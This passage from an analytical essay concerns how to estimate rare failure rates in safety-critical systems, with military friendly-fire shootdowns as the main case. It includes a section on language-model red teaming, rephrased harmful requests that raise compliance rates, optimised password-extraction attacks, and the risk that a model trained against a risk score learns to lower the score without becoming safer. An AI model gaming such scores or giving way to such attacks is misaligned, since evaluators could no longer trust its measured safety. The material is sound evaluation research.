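Another way to reduce the number of trials is to prove that the system never fails in most situations, then sample only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this with DiSE, a tool that divides a program's possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each one. Where it can't, it runs the program on random inputs from that region. In the paper's example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the total. One proof shows that it never fails on the other 99.43%, so each sample from the remainder is worth 176 ordinary ones.

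If the unproven part makes up a share w of field demands, the number of clean trials needed falls from 3/τ to 3w/τ, where τ is now the error rate to rule out. For a rate of 1 in a billion, a proof that covers all but one demand in 1,000 cuts the requirement from three billion trials to three million.

Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 small programs from a software verification competition. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. Plain sampling gave a tighter answer than DiSE on 62 of the programs, so combining proof with sampling helps mainly when failures are rare and confined to a small region.

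The proof suggested earlier would cover aircraft that give a valid IFF reply, so a battery would need testing only with silent ones. If 1% of friendly aircraft are silent, a claim of 1 in a million would then need 30,000 error-free trials with silent aircraft, instead of three million with all kinds. If 10% are silent in the war, it would need 300,000. Ray and Thakkar's guarantee assumes that testers know the frequencies exactly, and it covers only the program, not a crew that fires on its own judgement.

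### What a search for failures can show

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe a way to find the most likely route to a failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A simulated encounter contains many random disturbances, such as sensor noise and the way pilots respond. A learning algorithm chooses these disturbances instead of drawing them at random, and earns a reward for reaching a near mid-air collision by a probable route. (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.) The reward for probability matters because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong. For example, a driver can't avoid an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, but this rarely happens.

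Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only the new one fails. The Army could use a similar method to test each new release of Patriot's software. The algorithm would try different turns, transponder faults and gaps in radar coverage until the new version classified a friendly aircraft as hostile and the old one did not.

A search like this doesn't measure an error rate. Finding 50 misidentifications in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean the error rate is 5%, because the algorithm was designed to cause them. The probability of the most likely failure isn't the error rate either. One exact sequence of disturbances might have a probability of one in a trillion, but a million equally likely sequences that also cause failures would bring the total to one in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems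 using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches tend to converge on a single failure and miss the others. For such reasons, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks.

To estimate an error rate from a failure found by a search, the evaluator has to know how often the conditions for that failure occur. Suppose a search finds the silent, descending jet from the earlier example, and the battery errs in one of every ten reruns with random details. If planners can show that the situation arises in 1 flight in 100,000, the overall error rate is at least 1 in a million flights, since any other failures can only add to it. A search that finds nothing doesn't set an upper bound, because it may have missed failures.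 Testers can plant known faults in the software to check how well the search finds them, though real faults may be better hidden.

In red teaming, people or AI systems search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can be turned into importance sampling if you can calculate the weights. Calculating them requires knowing how likely the red team was to try each input. That probability is sometimes available when an algorithm chooses the inputs, but nobody can calculate it for a human expert who chooses them by intuition.

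### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Suppose a battery's software gives each track a threat score and labels it hostile above 100. In a test of 10,000 friendly tracks, the highest score is about 60, so the software makes no errors. The scores still show how quickly the number of tracks falls as the score rises, and an evaluator might extend that pattern to 100.

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, supplies a formula for the pattern. Under mild conditions, scores above a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

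P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, σ sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the number of tracks falls by the same proportion with each further point of score. A positive γ makes the tail thin out more slowly.

The table compares two tails that start from the same 100 tracks above a score of 40. Tail A has γ = 0 and σ = 4. Tail B has γ = 0.2 and σ = 3.2.

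| Score | Expected tracks above it, tail A | Expected tracks above it, tail B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 44 | 37 | 33 |
| 48 | 14 | 13 |
| 52 | 5 | 6 |
| 56 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 (labelled hostile) | 1 in 330 million tracks | 1 in 240,000 tracks |

No one could use the test results to tell these tails apart, but their error rates differ more than a thousandfold. Over the 2.46 million possible observations of friendly aircraft in Iraq, tail A would produce about 0.008 errors and tail B about 10.

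Formal statistics don't help much either. Only the 100 highest scores are informative about the tail, so the standard error of γ is about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 would fit both tails. A test of a million tracks would separate them, because about 67 scores would exceed 60 under tail A and about 173 under tail B.

Analysts sometimes fix γ in advance. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) sets it to zero in a contest to estimate how often extreme rainfall occurs in a climate model. To check this choice, it compares the highest observed values with those the fitted model generates. An evaluator could do the same by fitting a tail to scores between 40 and 50 and predicting how many lie above 56. But this tests the fit only within the range of the data, and the dangerous score here is 40 points beyond that range.

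The formula also describes only the kinds of track in the test. If all 10,000 transponders in the test worked, the highest scores would come from jets that happened to look a little like missiles. A silent transponder might raise a jet's score by 50 points at once, and the tail of the test scores would not reveal this.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers face the same problem with language models, which may answer billions of queries a day after tests on a few thousand. Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version in 2024. They gave three very small models random strings of text and asked how often each model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular unlikely token. They ran about four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation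 method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so n runs gave n² artificial cases. Importance sampling did best overall, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in quadratic logit decomposition because it doesn't search for inputs that produce the target, and such a search can be hopeless. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, although that output's probability would be easy to calculate.

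Parulekar and Liu retested these methods in 2026 on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. When they scored underestimates as much worse than overestimates, as an evaluator of catastrophic errors probably would, quadratic logit decomposition scored better than their method.

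Later work studied complete answers from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by altering each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampling answers from the altered model, and weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original model.

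Long answers make the weights unstable, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens just 10% more likely, the whole answer has a weight of about 1/14,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model to produce the rare event, but holds it back whenever a few large weights start to dominate. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training counted. Its estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 16.

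These probabilities can also change greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, rephrasing raised the chance that a model called Phi-4 would comply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to users.

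### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) try to use a small evaluation to predict how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful response. For each evaluation query, they measure the probability p that the model responds in some harmful way, even if it never does so in the test. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line, so they extend the line to predict the highest score among a larger number of queries.

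In effect, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the truth 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

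The method did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace such errors to several sources. Fitting a line to ten points adds noise, which on its own tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. Finally, the evaluation may be missing a rare kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

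Schwarzer and Niekum built a game to show what happens when an evaluation misses a kind of query that occurs in deployment. A model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Their solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast. In the game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the model safer. But the training data included the optimised attacks, so somebody had to know about them beforehand. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

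All these forecasts assume that deployment queries will resemble evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest using past queries or a small trial release, but they note that attackers adapt. Wu and Hilton need an input distribution that they can write down exactly. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case well on new queries, but they had split one set of reworded requests at random, so the two halves were alike. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest family in their game and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common measures of distance and still have very different extremes. Bounds based on such distances were likewise too loose for rare errors.

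### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator relies on the same assumption, since every situation in it comes from something its designers knew about. DOT&E's 2005 report describes a fault they might not have known about. In a live test that November, a Patriot unit fired two missiles at a target, then a third because of a false signal that a launch had failed, and all three missed. Another missile missed six days later. The Army was still looking for the causes when DOT&E wrote, and engineers can't program such a fault into a simulator until they find it. Faults in the connections between real units are more likely to appear in large exercises with allied forces, which DOT&E recommended in the same report.

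Someone designing a simulator in 2002 could easily have left out several factors that contributed to the Tornado shootdown, such as the battery's missing communications suite and the jet's probable power failure. If every simulated battery had its full equipment and every friendly transponder worked, the simulator could have run for years without producing that accident. It also would not have reproduced the crew's belief that a missile was about to kill them.

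Live flights are too few to confirm a simulated error rate of 1 in a million, but they can be used to check quantities the simulator relies on, such as how often transponders stop transmitting, how often the radar drops a track, and how threat scores are distributed among friendly aircraft. Even if these match closely, the simulated error rate could still be wrong, because a situation missing from the simulator could, like any untested class, add its whole frequency to the error rate.

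Engineers can also test a simulator by giving it the conditions of a real shootdown. If the simulated battery correctly identifies a silent Tornado descending towards an isolated crew, either someone has fixed the fault since 2003 or the simulator is missing part of what caused the accident.

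## What incidents and near misses can add to the estimate

Investigators of real shootdowns sometimes find faults that tests missed and near misses that the first official statements left out. In December 2025 the US Navy published its investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had shot down a friendly jet over the Red Sea a year earlier. The ship nearly shot down a second friendly jet about a minute later, and the Navy traced part of the problem to a software fault that affected many of its warships.

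### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an escort of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, fired a missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was coming in to land on the carrier. The two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, another Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile turning towards them. The pilot accelerated and put a hand on the ejection handle, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet without firing, though Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports only that the ship tracked that jet.

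The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier's aircraft had just made their first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had hit back sooner than the crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the carrier group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones.

By then several safeguards were not working properly. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and that its operators didn't know the IFF was faulty. People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage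 so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strike. In its official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake).

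Investigators concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. After the call "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to cease fire. But the ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order would have had to come within seconds to keep the ship from firing at the second jet.

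Much of this resembles the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. Both times, a jet was returning to base, its IFF did not identify it to the crew, and the crew expected missiles and lacked a reliable picture of the airspace. The resemblance is a good reason to test this combination separately, but it doesn't show how dangerous the combination is, because jets that returned safely under the same conditions did not prompt an investigation.

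### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is public about the two losses of 2026. The official account of the three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait is still CENTCOM's statement of 2 March. Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, the morning of 2 March in Kuwait, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM was still investigating the cause at the time, and nine months later the Associated Press had no further details on how the mistake happened.

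In March 2026 TWZ relayed a more specific account from the Wall Street Journal, in which three people familiar with initial reports blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this, but thought the damage to one jet and the survival of all six crew members fitted small air-to-air missiles better than large ground-launched ones. If the story is right, a pilot made the mistake, not a missile battery's crew, so it belongs in a different class of demand.

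Defenders in Kuwait had just made the opposite error, failing to stop a drone that struck Port Shuaiba on 1 March. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports the findings of a US Army investigation into the strike. This failure may have made people readier to fire the next morning, as happened to gunners in training exercises, but nobody has established this.

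The US military's preliminary finding is that another of its aircraft caused the loss of the F-16 on 4 December 2026. The loss followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. Pitas and Lang report that Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. The US military has not made clear whether anything hit the jet. The cause matters for the estimate because it would be a false-hostile error if a pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy, but not a misclassification if the pilot fired at a drone and the missile homed in on the F-16 instead.

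### Counting aircraft and counting episodes

An evaluator who wants a rate from these incidents first has to decide what to count:

| Incident | Aircraft lost | Aircraft fired on | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, December 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | 1 | Not public | 1 |
| Total | 5 | At least 5 | 3 |

The jet that the Gettysburg missed escaped only because of the path the ship's missile took. The crew had classified the jet as a missile and fired at it, so the incident is a complete error in a count of misidentifications, even though it is only a near miss in a count of losses.

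The usual way to put an interval around a small count is to assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Applied to the last two columns with public totals, it gives these exact 95% intervals for the number one would expect in a similar period:

| What is counted | Number | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
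| Aircraft lost | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 |
| Episodes | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |

Counting aircraft instead of episodes makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If one pilot decided that a formation was hostile and fired three missiles, that is only one decision. A fairer interval for aircraft multiplies the interval for episodes by the average of 5/3 aircraft per episode, which gives 1.0 to 14.6. Even that is too narrow, because three episodes are hardly enough to show how many aircraft might be destroyed in the next one.

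Clustering also makes a clean period more likely. Suppose the next two years are just as dangerous as the last two. If the five losses were independent, the chance of losing no aircraft would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. With three independent episodes it would be e⁻³, or 5%. So two quiet years would be weaker evidence of improvement than an analyst counting aircraft would think. (An analyst should also not start the clock on the day of the Gettysburg shootdown, since a period chosen to begin with an incident will always contain at least one.)

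Assuming independence can mislead even people who never calculate an interval. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes it as highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of all three would be one in a billion. But a pilot who has decided that the first jet is Iranian will probably think the same of the jets beside it. If each later mistake then has a 90% chance, the chance of all three is about 1 in 1,200. The close range is a better argument that the mistakes were improbable, because each shot gave the pilot another chance to look. The same article describes an earlier cluster from 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

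Lists of losses usually count aircraft rather than events. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged, from enemy fire or any other cause, in the war with Iran. Its twelve F-15Es appear in three entries, which cover three, one and eight aircraft. Treating the twelve as separate events would greatly overstate how much the list can show about risk.

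### A fault shared by many ships

More than 30 US surface warships took part in the same sustained combat operations as the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

A safeguard can be broken without causing any losses as long as the others work. Before the shootdown, many crews on those ships may have been relying on other safeguards without knowing it, so the number of days on which they had fired on no friendly aircraft did not show that their IFF worked.

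The shared fault also affects how many trials the record contains. In an invented example, 30 ships each spent 100 days in combat without firing on a friend. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 per ship-day for those 3,000 ship-days. But if the fault matters only when jets return to a carrier during a missile attack, and the ships went through ten such nights together, the sample is ten nights and the 95% upper bound is 26% per night.

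Pooling ships that run the same software is reasonable for learning how that version performs in the conditions the ships have met, but it gives only weak evidence about whether the next version will have a hidden fault. If faults arose separately on each ship, for instance from damaged antennas, 30 sound ships would put the chance of a fault on another ship below 10%. But if all 30 run one version of the software, they provide a single trial of whether the Navy's suppliers produce sound versions, and one success in one trial leaves any failure rate up to 95% possible.

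Because the ships share software, a fault found on one can be corrected on all of them. A single good investigation may therefore remove more risk than years of watching one ship would reveal. After the repair, the earlier clean record describes software no longer in use, and how much of that record still counts depends on what the repair changed.

### Turning near misses into a rate

Because shootdowns are so rare, an evaluator would like to learn from the more common events that stop short of one. Nuclear engineers do this with accident precursors, events at a reactor that went part of the way towards damaging its core. For each precursor, they estimate the probability that it would have gone the rest of the way. The same calculation for aircraft is

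rate of losses = frequency of precursors × chance that a precursor ends in a loss

If there are several kinds of precursor, the evaluator does this for each kind and adds the results, counting each event only once.

Suppose a navy's logs cover 10,000 ship-days in combat and record 40 episodes in which a crew classified a friendly aircraft as hostile. In one of them, the crew shot the aircraft down. Counting only the shootdown gives a rate of 1 per 10,000 ship-days, with an exact 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range.

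The 40 precursors can improve this estimate only if the chance that a precursor leads to a loss comes from evidence other than the log. If the evaluator takes that chance from the log, it is 1/40, and multiplying it by 40 precursors gives the one recorded loss, with all its uncertainty.

Tests could supply that evidence. Suppose testers stage the same kind of misclassification for 200 crews, and five crews fire. If a crew that fires always hits, the chance that a misclassification leads to a loss is 2.5%, and the estimate is again 1 loss per 10,000 ship-days. But its 95% interval is now about 0.4 to 2.5, so the top is only about six times the bottom. The testers didn't have to wait for misclassifications to happen on their own, and the log already shows how often they do.

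This precision depends on several assumptions, which the evaluator can test by changing them one at a time:

- **Complete reporting.** If crews report only one near miss in four, there were really 160, and the true rate is 4 losses per 10,000 ship-days. The interval above would not even include it.
- **Similar conditions.** The tests may have taken place in calm conditions, while four of the 40 real episodes happened during an attack. If half of crews would fire during an attack, the expected number of losses is 36 × 0.025 + 4 × 0.5, or 2.9.
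- **Independent precursors.** If eight equipment faults caused all 40 episodes, five each, the estimate stays at 1 but the interval widens to about 0.3 to 3.0.
- **No other route to a loss.** A pilot might see an aircraft and fire within seconds, leaving no near miss for any log to record. If such cases cause one more loss per 10,000 ship-days, the true total is 2.

Underreporting is probably the hardest of these to rule out, because a crew that nearly fired on a friendly aircraft has little reason to report it and may never learn that the aircraft was friendly. It is also dangerous because it makes the estimated rate too low. If a navy punished people for reporting near misses, for example, reports would fall and the navy would appear to become safer.

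Equipment faults are easier to count because they don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The Gettysburg's IFF and data-link failures, which had gone on for weeks, were precursors too. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. A precursor study could have started with how often a ship's IFF failed without its operators knowing, then used tests to estimate how often a crew unaware of such a failure would fire on a returning jet. These probabilities would have to be conditional on the earlier failures, for the reasons given in the section on the 2003 shootdowns.

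Near misses that become public only because a loss was investigated are a poor guide to how often a near miss becomes a loss. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, one of three jets that the ship reportedly targeted was lost. Treating the three as independent trials gives a 33% chance of loss, with an interval from 0.8% to 91%. But if no jet had been lost, there might have been no public report. CENTCOM's first release mentioned only the aircraft that the ship had shot down, and the Navy published its account of the near miss a year later. If the public hears about near misses only when a loss accompanies them, every night on the public record will include a loss, however many other nights ended safely.

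### What investigations leave out

Investigators are looking for the cause of one event, so they have little reason to collect exposure counts. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces from October 2023 until the shootdown, a rough measure of how often crews faced real threats. To estimate a false-hostile rate, an evaluator would need the number of friendly aircraft that the same crews tracked and correctly left alone.

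Public lists of losses also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The Congressional Research Service compiled its list of 81 aircraft from news reports and official statements, and warned that the number might change. An earlier version, described in Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), counted 42, and its compilers had no access to classified damage assessments. A better list would improve the numerator, but the denominator, the number of flights or friendly tracks, would still have to come from data that the armed forces hold.

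Comparable cases that ended well are also missing. The figure of 7 days out of 45 is hard to interpret without knowing how much time other ships spent with their groups. If a third of all cruisers had been away just as much, and time apart had no effect on safety, we would still expect about a third of the cruisers that shot down a friendly aircraft to have been away that much. To estimate how much separation raises the risk, someone would have to compare ships that shot down a friendly aircraft with ships that did not, and do the same for faulty IFF, tired crews and every other suspected cause.

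As with the Tornado, a long list of causes doesn't show that the accident was unlikely. If investigators spent a year examining an ordinary night on another ship, they might also find a broken radio, a missed briefing and a watch team that hadn't been told something important. Until someone does this, nobody can say which of the Gettysburg's problems were unusual.

Redactions remove more detail from incident reports. The Navy withheld many of the conclusions in its 152-page Gettysburg report, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the Truman's deployment that the Navy released together. The redacted facts could include some that an evaluator needs most, such as exactly when a ship's IFF fails and how the combat system treats an aircraft that doesn't reply.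 An enemy would want to know these too. An evaluator with clearance could use them, but an outsider has to allow for a range of possibilities.

Even published facts can be uncertain. Air Force Times reports that the Truman arrived in the Red Sea ten days before the shootdown, while TWZ reports seven. The difference hardly matters for explaining the accident, but it would matter to an analyst testing whether crews make more mistakes in their first week.

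### Logs that do not record the type of error

The armed forces could supply much of the missing exposure from their own logs, if the logs are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what happens when a log records that a system made an error but not which kind. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can block a planned manoeuvre unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. For an air-defence system, the equivalents are false-hostile errors and missed threats.

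Missing error-type labels do little harm to a simple upper bound, as long as the evaluator assumes the worst. Salako and Muhammad imagine a log of 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. If the log shows which two errors were false-hostile, the 95% bound on their rate is about 1 in 7,900 decisions. If it shows only that there were four errors in total, the evaluator can treat all four as false-hostile and report a less precise but still safe bound of 1 in 5,500.

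Problems can arise when an assessor combines the log with prior beliefs. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. After a single error, an assessor who doesn't know its type can end up far more confident than one who does, even though one would expect the method to remain cautious when the data are vague. It does remain cautious when the log contains no errors, and the missing labels then make no difference.

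The earlier example shows why. The assessor who started out 80% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 was, after 17,300 clean trials, 95% confident that it was no higher than 1 in 10,000. Suppose both rates now cover errors of either kind, the minimum total rate is still one in a million, and an error then occurs.

If the log records only "one error", the assessor's confidence falls to 18%, as before. If it records a false-hostile error, a sceptic can raise a new objection. Perhaps the good systems this assessor has in mind hardly ever make false-hostile errors, and nearly all of their rare mistakes are missed threats. In that case a false-hostile error is strong evidence that this system isn't one of the good ones. How strong it is depends on the lowest false-hostile rate that the assessor considers possible:

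| What the log records | Lowest false-hostile rate considered possible | Confidence after the error | Total trials needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error of unknown type | Not used | 18% | 62,000 |
| One false-hostile error | 1 in 2 million | 9% | 76,000 |
| One false-hostile error | 1 in a billion | 0.02% | 145,000 |
| One false-hostile error | Zero | 0% | Never |

Every row describes the same event. Omitting the event's type from the log hides the sceptic's objection without making the system any safer. The method's guarantee covers only priors combined with the data the method receives, so it can't account for a detail the log omits.

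The gap can be much larger for the extremely low error rates expected of self-driving cars. In Salako and Muhammad's own example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor errs less than about once in 9 billion decisions, and assumes that each type of error happens at least once in a million billion. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records the type of error, returning to 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further decisions without an error. If it doesn't, the calculated number is only about a thousandth of that, so the assessor could declare the system safe again far too early.

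They propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that could have produced the log and keeping the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled errors, the possible combinations are two false-hostile errors, two missed threats, or one of each. This restores the caution, but it may also show that no amount of further testing will be enough. In that case, finding out what the errors were could help the assessor more than running millions of new trials.

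I think this result is a strong argument for better labels, but an evaluator should not take the most pessimistic row of the table literally. Confidence of exactly zero comes from allowing for the possibility that good systems never make one kind of error, which few people would believe of an air-defence system. The assessor still has to set a lowest possible rate for each type of error, though, and the table shows how much the confidence depends on that number, which the assessor may never have thought about.

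Labels can also be wrong, which Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't cover. They point out that if a monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, nobody can be sure the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model. A similar doubt may remain after a crew destroys an unidentified object over the sea at night. If a friendly jet fails to return, the mistake is obvious, but the wreckage of a civilian drone might never be found.

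The calculations also leave out near misses, because they count each decision only as a success or one of two kinds of error. The true label is often easier to get for a near miss, since the aircraft survived and its equipment recorded its position. After each day's flying, a navy could match those recordings with the tracks on its ships' computers and list every friendly aircraft that a crew had called unknown or hostile. The list would include mistakes that no crew member had noticed, and the total number of matched tracks would provide the exposure count that investigations lack.

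## Procedures that limit exposure, and how to test them

In the first section's imaginary war, 400 friendly flights with silent transponders lead to about four misidentifications, and the other 39,600 flights lead to almost none. Forbidding crews to fire on silent aircraft would prevent all four, but it would also let every enemy through, because enemy aircraft don't answer IFF queries either. Less drastic limits protect most friendly aircraft and let through only some threats. An evaluator who can't show that the error rate is low enough can recommend such limits, which are often easier to test than the error rate.

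Each procedure changes a different part of the sum of exposure times error rate:

| Procedure | What it changes | Evidence that it works | Cost in missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe return corridors, height limits, no-fire areas | How many friendly aircraft a crew may fire on | Logs of how many aircraft keep to the limits, and how often crews respect them | Attackers in the protected airspace |
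| Weapons held until a commander releases them | When a crew may fire | Logs of releases and of friendly flights at those times | Attacks that arrive before the release |
| Mode 5 IFF | How many friendly aircraft seem silent | Share of friendly flights that answer | Small, unless an enemy can copy the replies |
| Visual check, or approval from a higher command post | Chance that a wrong label leads to a shot | Trials with wrong labels and trials with real threats | Threats that the checker clears or that strike during the delay |
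| Use only in tested conditions | How many demands fall in untested classes | Trials of whether crews notice that conditions have changed | Threats that arrive while the system is out of use |

### Cutting exposure

After the 2003 shootdowns the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are strips of airspace where friendly aircraft can fly home without batteries firing on them. Suppose that a force would otherwise shoot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights. With corridors, 90% of flights stay inside, and crews respect the corridors 99% of the time. The expected losses fall to

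2 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.22

Most of the remaining risk is to the 10% of flights outside the corridors. Crews may become more suspicious of those aircraft because friendly aircraft are supposed to be inside the corridors. If crews were five times as likely to misidentify them, expected losses would be about 1.0, and the corridors would have prevented only half the losses. Damaged aircraft are probably among the most likely to stray, and their transponders may have failed too.

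Evaluators need only a fairly small sample to estimate the share of aircraft that stray from their corridors. If 40 of 400 logged flights leave the corridor, the 95% interval for that share is about 7% to 13%. But peacetime logs may understate how many would stray in a war. The battery crews also have to know where the corridors are, and planners have to allow for the batteries' positions, as they failed to do for the Tornado.

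Holding weapons until a commander releases them limits how long crews are free to fire. If commanders release weapons only during missile warnings, and warnings cover 2% of a war, crews are free to fire during only about 820 of the 41,000 flights. The rule prevents only errors that would have happened outside warnings. That would be 98% of errors if they were spread evenly across flights, but only 10% if the other 90% happen during warnings. The Gettysburg and Kuwait shootdowns both happened during or soon after enemy attacks, when commanders would be least willing to hold fire. The rule would also stop crews from firing at missiles that arrive without warning. If one in ten did, crews would have been unable to fire at about one of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged in 2003.

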